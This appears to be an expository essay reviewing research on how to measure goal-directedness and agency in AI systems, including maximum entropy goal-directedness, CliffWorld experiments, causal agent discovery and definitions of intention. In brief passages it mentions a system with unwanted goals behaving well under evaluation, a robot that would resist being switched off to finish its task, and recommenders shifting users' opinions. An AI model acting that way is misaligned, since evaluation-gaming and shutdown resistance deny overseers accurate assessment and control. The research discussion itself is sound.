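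That short description predicts that the network will probably beat a weak opponent, but predicting its next move requires knowing which moves are best, which nobody can calculate in most positions. The network also makes mistakes, which the weights predict exactly and the goal does not. If the weights took 100 million bits to write down, and the goal left two bits of uncertainty about each move, the weights would become the better description after 50 million moves. An imperfect agent can therefore count as a device once the record of its moves is long enough, even if it always plays to win.

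### Systems that pursue goals badly

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that the intentional stance does not account for systems that pursue a goal without taking the best actions. He argues that to find the goals of such systems, researchers have to examine how they think, not just what they do. He adds that the stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about animals and familiar machines, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters.

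The gridworld experiment partly answers the first objection. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, so at least 15 of its moves were mistakes. The agent description was still favored by odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness also allows for imperfect pursuit.) But the error rate ε treats mistakes as random, and real limitations are more systematic. A chess program that looks only two moves ahead rarely makes simple blunders but keeps falling into deeper traps. A description with random errors would predict too many simple blunders and too few falls into traps.

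Dennett advises starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require. But without limits on the revisions, an observer could excuse any failure. A chess program that loses every game might be a poor player with the goal of winning, or its goal might be to lose. Offering it a free queen would help separate these explanations, since a poor player trying to win will usually take it.

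One could also add agents with limited search depth to the agent mixture and infer the depth from the program's games. Ngo's first objection therefore counts against the simple error model more than against the whole approach. The second objection is harder to answer, because the observer still has to know which goals and limitations to include.

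## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues made Dennett's test quantitative. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly at random. Unlike the agent-device comparison, MEG does not compare go、based predictions with predictions from mechanical rules.

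### The definition

A utility function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MEG therefore makes a separate prediction for each level of success:

1. Take a utility function *U* and list every level of expected utility that some policy could attain.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This policy pursues *U* exactly that well and assumes nothing else about the system.
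3. From all these policies, pick the one that best predicts the observed choices, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave them.
4. Subtract the score that uniform guessing would get.

If the system has *n* possible actions at each decision, the formula is

MEG_*U*(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the observed policy, π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

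In an MDP, each policy from step 2 has a *soft-optimal* form:

π_β(*a* | *s*) = e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_*b* e^(β*Q*(*s*, *b*)).

For a single decision, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. When more decisions follow, *Q* also accounts for them, assuming the system makes them with the same degree of randomness. When the *rationality parameter* β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy favours better actions more strongly, and a negative β favours worse ones. A soft-optimal policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility less often than mistakes that lose a little, unlike an agent with a fixed error rate.

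Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on, and utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. A soft-optimal mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).
2. This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
3. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. Uniform guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

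A mouse that always reaches the cheese has an infinite β. The prediction is then perfect and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is very unlikely to be doing so by chance. For those who find it odd to call this mouse directed at cheese, they suggest making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, which would give the mouse −0.69. The signed version seems better for identifying what a system's goal is, and the unsigned one for detecting that it has a goal.

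### What raises and lowers the score

MEG can be read as the average evidence each run of the task provides for the goal over pure chance. Ten runs with the 0.8 mouse give about 1.9 nats of evidence, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 in favour of the best-fitting cheese-seeking policy. With the perfect mouse, the odds after ten runs are 1,024 to 1.

The score is never negative, because the uniform policy is always among the candidates in step 2. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, which a system reaches by following the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Longer tasks with more options therefore allow higher scores. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one scores ln 2 per decision, or about 69 over a hundred decisions. The perfect mouse also scores ln 2 per decision. Dennett's borderline case therefore counts as clearly goal-directed, because MEG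 does not compare the goal with the rule "if it is too cold, start heating", which would predict the thermostat's behaviour just as well.

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change MEG. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The machine-learning researcher Brian Ziebart had earlier used maximum entropy to infer utility functions from behaviour, but putting a known function into his formula fixes β at 1. MacDermott and colleagues show that doubling the utilities then raises the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the goal is the same. For the 0.8 mouse, the same change lowers it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this by choosing β separately for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves β.

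A system also scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so the prediction is just a uniform guess.

In an MDP, the best-predicting policy always has the same expected utility as the observed policy, and the formula implies that MEG depends only on this feature of the observed policy. A mouse that always finds cheese on the left but finds it only six times in ten on the right succeeds eight times in ten overall. It therefore scores 0.19, the same as the mouse whose mistakes are evenly spread. For a known goal, MEG thus measures performance on a different scale, and a low score may be due to lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural measures in general.

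A better model of the mouse can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose the mouse's nose points the right way eight times in ten and the mouse always follows it. If the model assumes that the mouse observes the cheese's true position, MEG is 0.19. If the model assumes that the mouse observes only the smell, the mouse is doing the best it can with what it knows, and MEG is 0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) corrects for skill directly. It compares a system's performance with what the system could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means random performance. A system that measures blocks badly will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. This method requires a separate estimate of each relevant ability, and a score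 above 1 would mean the estimate was wrong.

### Unknown goals and goals along the way

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. For example, a content recommender might be influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves, such as the class of all functions of certain *target variables*. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three functions: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese, and one that is indifferent.

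The target must include enough context. Suppose a language-model agent books flights to conferences, which are in Paris half the time and Rome the other half, and always books the right city. MEG is 0.69 if the target is whether the flight goes to the right city, but 0 if the target is only the flight's destination, because no fixed preference between Paris and Rome predicts the bookings. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction in the target for agents that follow instructions.

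They also prove a theorem about goals that a system pursues as a means to something else. If a system's decisions affect a distant target *T* only through some intermediate variables *S*, and *T* depends on nothing else that is connected with the decisions, then

MEG for *T* ≤ MEG for *S*.

The proof converts any utility function for *T* into one for *S* by giving each value of *S* the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so each candidate policy for *T* is also a candidate for *S*. MacDermott and colleagues call *S* a *pseudo-terminal goal*, since a system that pursues *S* only as a means to *T* looks just like one that pursues *S* for its own sake. An agent directed at an outcome next week must be at least as directed at the state tomorrow that determines that outcome. The flight's destination is not a pseudo-terminal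 goal, because attendance also depends on the conference's location, which influenced the booking.

This is useful for testing because observers don't have to wait for the distant outcome. If a system scores low for everything through which it could affect next week, that is evidence against it having goals about next week. But a high score does not show whether the system would drop the intermediate goal once that goal stopped being useful.

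### The CliffWorld experiments

For a known utility function in an MDP, an algorithm can find MEG by adjusting β:

1. Start with some value of β and work backwards from the last decision to find the soft-optimal policy.
2. Subtract this policy's expected utility from that of the observed policy.
3. Raise β in proportion to the difference, or lower it if the difference is negative, and repeat.

For the 0.8 mouse, the observed expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β starts at zero and each step adds the full difference between observed and predicted expected utility, β goes to 0.6, 0.663 and 0.683 and approaches 0.693. The score has a single peak in β, so the search can't stop at a lower one. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it as a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search may stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on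 the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they mixed increasing proportions of random moves into the policy. In the other, they extended the goal region to two, three or four squares along the top row and the back column, and measured an optimal policy for each region.

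| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |

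Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random, but the score for the environment's reward falls much faster, probably because of the cliff. Random moves are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, and there they lose a lot of reward, so the policy earns little and appears only weakly directed at that reward. A utility function that gives the cliff less weight predicts the same moves far better.

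Making the goal easier also lowers the score for the environment's reward, apart from a small rise at four squares, even though every policy in that experiment is optimal. This is because success provides less evidence of goal-directedness when more policies achieve the goal. For example, suppose a mouse can enter one of three tunnels and always takes the left one. If only that tunnel contains cheese, the mouse scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the middle tunnel contains cheese too, the best prediction splits the probability between the two, and the score falls to ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41. If all three contain cheese, the score is zero.

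The unknown-utility score stays high because the algorithm can choose a narrower goal. In CliffWorld, the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy well. A function that rewards only the cheese in the left tunnel restores the mouse's score to 1.10. However, the search can miss the best function. With one goal square, it found a function that scores only 34.3, although its network should in principle be able to represent the environment's reward, which scores 37.8.

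### Limits of the measure

The choice of variables affects MEG more than anything else. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for its own position. As in the triviality argument, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target includes the system's own actions. Measuring a language model against the text it produces would therefore reveal little. Leaving actions out of the target avoids this problem, but the observer may then also leave out the variable that matters. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that certain variables provide about a policy, and a low score as absence of evidence.

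MEG also measures a system's behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ in a single move at the start can end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. In the training mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, MEG could not have distinguished a cheese-seeking network from a corner-seeking one. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals could behave well under evaluation because doing so serves those goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG after deliberately changing the environment, which would bring it closer to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, but they leave this to future work.

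The other limits are practical. Recordings of a system's behaviour are enough to estimate its policy, but not to calculate what the soft-optimal policies would do. The observer must therefore be able to run other policies in the same environment, which rules out many deployed systems. The method may also require far too much computation when there are many variables, and a grid of forty squares gives little idea of how it would scale.

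### The absent cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and they use MEG as their main example of a behavioural measure. Three of their cases concern goals that a system cannot affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard's first example is a mouse in a grid without cheese. They argue that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which means that supposing the mouse wants cheese doesn't help to predict its behaviour. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That would be a good objection to a measure that divided each score by the maximum, but MEG doesn't do this.

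The case does reveal the opposite weakness, which is that the measure can miss goal-directed behaviour. A mouse that methodically searches an empty grid is surely looking for something, like the cat at the empty mousehole, yet it scores zero for cheese. Including trials with cheese fixes this. If cheese is present in half the trials, and the mouse always goes to it when it is there and wanders otherwise, its score is 0.35.

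In the second case a stone replaces the mouse. A stone has one available action, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may cover this case. But the result depends on describing the stone correctly. If a modeller wrongly gives it a choice between left, right and staying put, the stone always stays and never gets the cheese. That is worse than random, so MEG gives it a score of 0.41 for avoiding cheese. The mistake is to include moves the stone cannot make, but with an unfamiliar machine, modellers may not know which moves are possible.

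The third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the answer depends on how one formalises the situation, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. The zero-influence theorem, as stated, applies only to models in which no causal path connects the choice to the utility. But its proof requires only that all policies have equal expected utility, which is true here under either formalisation, so the score is zero in both.

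These cases are therefore weak objections to MEG, and Rajcic and Søgaard call them technical problems that could easily be addressed. They suggest that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help. For the stone, this correction seems to make matters worse, because the stone's best performance is the same as its random performance, so it would qualify for a score of both 1 and 0.

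### How finely to describe a goal

The objection about granularity is stronger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell whether a system's goal consists of a given set of propositions or of that set plus one more. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Someone who wants cheese may or may not be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal ownership of the cheese. Listing every such condition in advance is impractical outside toy examples.

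Some of these differences show up in behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one with a rat that wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. The goals share a part but produce different behaviour, and the relation between the parts of a goal and the parts of the behaviour is far from obvious. An observer can tell the rats apart by watching where they go, but if the blue and pink cheeses were in the same place, the observer would have to move one of them first.

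When MEG is used to search for the best utility function, it tends to select a goal that is too narrow if the observer has not tested cases that would distinguish it from a broader one. The mouse that always takes the left tunnel scores 1.10 for "the cheese on the left" and 0.41 for "any cheese", even if it would eat either and the left tunnel is just closer. The same thing happened in CliffWorld, where a policy built to be optimal for four goal squares scored higher for a narrower utility function than for its true objective. An observer who took the highest-scoring function as the agent's goal would not have expected the agent to go to another square when someone blocked the nearest ones.

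There may thus be a fairly stable answer to how goal-directed a system is, even without one to what its goal is. This supports part of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion, but further tests can still favour one description of the goal over another. For example, blocking the left tunnel would show that "any cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour better. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but many of them don't matter for most purposes.

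### Agents that respond to one another

MEG represents a decision problem as a causal graph without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this works only for a single agent whose environment doesn't react to it as another agent would. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph has a loop, and multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps no longer gives the probability of an outcome.

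Game theory can handle such cases by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its policy alone, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It also restricts the mice to cooperating or competing under standard assumptions. Another approach is to model each mouse as reasoning about the other's reasoning. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, for example, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The computation required for these models grows even faster, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to measure.

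The loop arises partly from how the example is described. Mice that move at the same moment cannot see each other's moves until afterwards. If they move repeatedly, each move depends on the other mouse's previous one, and a graph with a separate variable for each step has no loop. An observer can then treat the first mouse as part of the second's environment and compute MEG for the second as usual, provided the first mouse's policy stays fixed. The difficulty returns if the first mouse adapts, because MEG compares the second mouse's observed policy with others it might have followed, and the first mouse might have responded differently to those.

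Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, handle loops with two layers. The first describes events and has no loops, while the second describes how each agent's policy responds to the others' policies and may contain loops. Finding a consistent solution can still take a lot of computation, so they also ask when a whole group's behaviour can be predicted by treating it as one agent.

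One study simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefited from pollution at home but disliked the world total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed no change. Under a voting system designed to make honest voting in each citizen's interest, it was 0.062 against 1.254. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 5.08, slightly worse than the baseline's 4.65. So a country's collective goal predicted its behaviour well under the first two voting rules but not under the third. The simulation was a proof of concept in which the countries' utility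 functions had the same form as the citizens', but it shows that mutual influence doesn't always prevent measurement.

MEG has a harder problem when the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Suppose a mouse must leave by one of two holes while a cat guards one of them. If the cat can learn any pattern in the mouse's choices, the mouse does best by choosing each hole half the time. This uniform policy always scores zero, so a mouse playing optimally to survive gets the same score as one that chooses at random because it doesn't care whether it is caught. To tell them apart, the observer would have to make the cat favour one hole and see whether the mouse switched to the other.

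### Rajcic and Søgaard on looking inside

An alternative is to look for goals inside the system, as Xu and Rivera did with their classifier, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works either. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, so a classifier trained on some of them may not recognise the rest. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, and an astronaut may travel to Venus while thinking of it only as the Evening Star.

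To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be detected inside a network. Raw weights are hard to interpret because many different settings can compute the same thing. Xu and Rivera instead used the activations that a network produces while running. Sorting points into two groups is also a very limited example of having a goal.

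Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents before deployment, instead of measuring their goals. Observers could look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without attributing mental states. The proposal is sensible as a safety precaution, and they acknowledge its main weakness, which is that people may later use the systems in ways that no simulation covered. But the problem of granularity remains. A system persists towards some outcome, and whoever scores the simulation must still decide which one it is, such as whether the mouse that kept returning to the left tunnel was persisting towards cheese or towards the left.

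## Goal-directedness as adapting to changed consequences

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that always turns right behave identically while the cheese is on the right, so MEG gives them the same score. If an experimenter moved the cheese to the left and gave both mice time to find out, only the first would start turning left. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

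### Why observation is not enough

The definition concerns what a system would do under conditions that may never arise, so a record of its ordinary behaviour can't settle whether it is an agent. Natural variation in the conditions is limited evidence, because several of them can change together. Suppose a keeper puts the cheese on the left on some days and on the right on others, and leaves a lamp on at the same end. If the mouse always goes to that end, it may be following either the cheese or the light. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. An experimenter who moves the cheese but not the lamp can see which one the mouse follows.

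The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, even a mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way. Researchers therefore distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which a system can take into account when it settles on a policy, from *post-policy* interventions, which happen after the policy is fixed. The definition applies to pre-policy interventions.

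### Mechanism variables and the discovery procedure

Kenton and colleagues start with an ordinary causal model. In their example of the mouse on the ice, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They then attach a *mechanism variable* to each ordinary variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes:

- the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy;
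- the mechanism for the position is *p*, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, which is 0.75;
- the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*, the probability that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy depends on the mechanisms through which its actions take effect. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow edges between mechanisms and use those edges to identify agents.

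A repeated experiment shows how mechanism variables differ from ordinary variables. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times, and the mouse learns only between rounds. The experimenter can intervene on a mechanism by making the ice more slippery in every round and waiting for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Pushing the mouse to one side in a single round is an intervention on an ordinary variable, because the mouse has no chance to change its policy in response.

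The procedure for discovering agents has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one and see whether the other responds. If it does for some setting of the rest, draw an edge.
2. Check whether each edge between mechanisms is *terminal*. An edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if *V*'s mechanism still responds when *W* has no further effects, but stops responding when *V* has none.
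3. For every terminal edge, label *V* a decision and *W* a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance events.

A terminal edge indicates that *V* adapts for the sake of its consequences and that *W* matters for its own sake.

For the mouse, the expected utility of going right minus that of going left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 at the original settings. The experiments then go as follows:

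1. Moving the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 changes the difference to −0.4, and the mouse switches to going left. There is an edge from the cheese's mechanism to the policy.
2. With the cheese back at *q* = 0.9, making the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25 also gives −0.4. The mouse now does best to aim left and slip right, so there is an edge from the position's mechanism to the policy.
3. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The edge from the position's mechanism is therefore not terminal.
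4. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut off on that side. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses, it stops adapting to the cheese's location. The edge from the cheese's mechanism is therefore terminal.

The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is only a means of getting it. MEG cannot distinguish the utility from the means using ordinary behaviour. At the original settings, the mouse always goes right and scores 0.69 both for getting cheese and for being on the right.

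Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention, and another that experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. A third, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, nearly restates the definition. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure applies the definition correctly, but gives little independent reason to accept the definition.

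The procedure also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. For example, if a robot and a human share a utility function, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It can also require many experiments. With twenty two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs to test and 262,144 settings of the other eighteen variables for each pair, or nearly 100 million cases at worst.

Even as a thought experiment, the procedure can expose errors in safety analysis. One proposal would reward a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, apparently removing any incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly fit such models to past user data. If the content affected people's opinions differently, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. The policy therefore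 adapts to how the recommender influences people, which the proposal's original diagram did not show.

Another example is a reinforcement learner with a *critic*, which estimates the reward for each action, and an *actor*, which chooses actions using those estimates. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is accuracy. The procedure identifies both parts as agents. If one models the pair as a single unit, the procedure identifies that unit as an agent that pursues reward.

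### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat changes its actions all the time, but its policy of calling for more heat the further the room falls below the set point stays the same. Levine's test of connecting its output to an air conditioner shows that this policy doesn't adapt when its consequences change. With a proportional heater, a set point of 20°C and an outside temperature of 0°C, the room settled at 16°C. If an air conditioner of equal strength replaces the heater, it removes 1.6 degrees per hour at 16°C and the room loses another 1.6 to the outside, so the room cools at 3.2 degrees per hour. By 10°C it is cooling at 5 degrees per hour, because the larger error increases the thermostat's output. Levine adds that a system that kept succeeding after such changes would need a world-model.

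The rewiring changes how the thermostat's output affects the room's temperature, and the thermostat's policy does not change in response. By the definition of Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But a designer who knew that the output would control an air conditioner would have built the thermostat to respond to temperature in the opposite way, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

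Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues' post summarising their work, objected that people think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with its creation process is a counterintuitive object. Ryan Carey asked in the same discussion whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who worked on the definition, replied that evolution would have given humans a different reflex in a different environment, so the decision behind the reflex is evolution's. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or reshaped by evolution.

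The contrast is needed because even a rock can inherit agency from the person who shaped it. If a mason cuts a rock to fit a pipe, the rock and the mason together would adapt to a wider pipe, but the rock itself still can't do anything. The designer's ability to adapt explains why a thermostat suits a heater, but it doesn't help predict what the thermostat will do after someone rewires it, when the designer may be dead. For that prediction, the agency lies with whatever can still change the thermostat's policy, such as a householder who notices the cold and calls an electrician.

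Under the negative-feedback definition, the thermostat has a goal of its own because it compensates for an open window. This is compatible with the conclusion about rewiring, because rewiring changes what the thermostat's actions do, while an open window changes the temperature.

### Frozen policies

The same issue arises for trained networks. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a network to steer a robot to a charging point, and then stop updating its weights. If someone swaps the robot's left and right motors before training, the network learns to send the opposite commands and the robot reaches the charging point, but if the swap happens after training, the robot turns the wrong way. So whether the network seems to adapt depends on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the trained policy in general is not.

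This is consistent with the paper's treatment of the thermostat but only partly satisfactory, because arguments about risk usually concern what a system does once people are using it. A frozen network could play chess better than any human, in positions it had never seen, and still not count as an agent under this definition, because it would fail if someone changed how the pieces move.

The training process may also have a different goal from the network it produces. In the mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, training would have produced a different network if the researchers had moved the cheese, so the procedure would label the cheese as the utility. But the finished network went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, so someone who assumed it shared the training process's goal would have predicted the wrong route.

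A system with frozen weights can sometimes still adapt. For example, a thermostat with a small memory would recover from the rewiring if it reversed its output whenever ten minutes of calling for heat had made the room colder. But if a policy is a rule that takes the whole history into account, the thermostat's policy never changes, because the rule included the reversal from the start.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of repeated choices suggests how to handle this case. They consider an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, such as slot machines. Its choice in the second round depends on the payout in the first, and when they merge the rounds into one model, this dependence becomes an edge from the payout mechanism to the policy. By the same method, the thermostat with a memory adapts if each ten minutes counts as a round, but has a fixed policy if the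 whole winter is one round. The definition does not set the length of a round, so whoever applies it must choose one.

A better way to deal with frozen policies is to say how quickly a system adapts and to which changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, take this approach. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. They use Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others, and place language models in the last group because people can teach them things in a prompt. They also propose measuring:

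- how quickly a system adapts;
- how well it performs after a change compared with before;
- which changes to its environment it can handle;
- which changes to its utility function it can handle.

On this view, a simple thermostat adapts only when someone redesigns it, and a frozen robot controller adapts only when someone retrains it, but a language model can adapt within a conversation. The proposal is still a sketch, and its measures don't yet combine into a single definition.

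### Choosing the mechanisms

The main technical dispute is over the objection by MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the causal definition, that it leaves "mechanism" undefined. In their standard example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes there. A modeller can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism that determines which position yields cheese. The causal structure is the same in both models, but the procedure finds an agent only in the second.

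Carey raised a similar objection and concluded that the definition is better at showing how hard it is to identify agents than at showing how to identify them. Everitt replied that knowing the ordinary variables of a repeated game is enough for a natural division. This works for a mouse that faces the same choice every day, but it is less helpful for a language-model agent planning one wedding, because nothing in the task marks the boundaries between rounds. Leventov pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so even in a repeated game the policy may not stay fixed within a round.

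Leventov also objected that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, the modeller can imagine it to be anything. Everitt answered that the experiments are valuable because someone could run them in principle, which makes informal arguments more precise. That is a fair defence of the definition as a way of clarifying concepts, but it gives little support for using the definition as a routine test.

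The choice of variables affects the labels too. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, with one variable for its blueprint, one for the finished thermometer and one for whether its readings are correct. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings instead makes it the utility. Each description is reasonable, but a statement that something "is a decision" is incomplete unless it lists the other variables.

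MEG doesn't require researchers to label mechanisms, and it gives a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but the causal test has other advantages. It can handle a system with only two possible behaviours. Kenton and colleagues consider such systems a weakness of compression-based methods, because their behaviour already has a very short description. The causal test can also distinguish a goal from things that usually accompany it, as when an experimenter moves the cheese but leaves the lamp. MEG would also do this if researchers computed it under interventions. Even then, experimenters can only distinguish things that they think to vary independently. If the cheese they move is always yellow, they can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow.

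### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to define the intention behind an action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows that the fire will destroy it.

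An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient on its own. Suppose Alice gives £30 to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax, and each benefit is worth £20 to her. Giving leaves her £30 better off, although no single benefit would cover the £30 she gives.

1. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth £20, so she would still give.
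2. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth £40, so she would stop giving.
3. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest set that removes her reason to give. Every benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three.
4. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which is worth nothing to her. It belongs to no smallest set, because the set would work just as well without it, so she doesn't intend it.

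The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off on the way, if these steps are necessary for getting the coffee. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent never intends an outcome it believes it can't influence. They contrast this with an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, using the example of a recommender whose goal is to keep people watching. If its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app on, the earlier definition implies that the recommender intends this, even if it can't make anyone fall asleep.

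These judgements depend on the agent's beliefs. In a standard example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

A machine's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. Following Kenton and colleagues, it represents a system by the policy it adopts under each intervention. It counts an outcome as intended if guaranteeing that outcome makes the system change its policy. As before, the outcome may be part of a smallest set. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system is optimal under every intervention and follows a policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternatives. This last condition is demanding. A robot that kept watering plants out of habit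 after their growth was guaranteed would fail the behavioural test, even if it had started watering them to make them grow.

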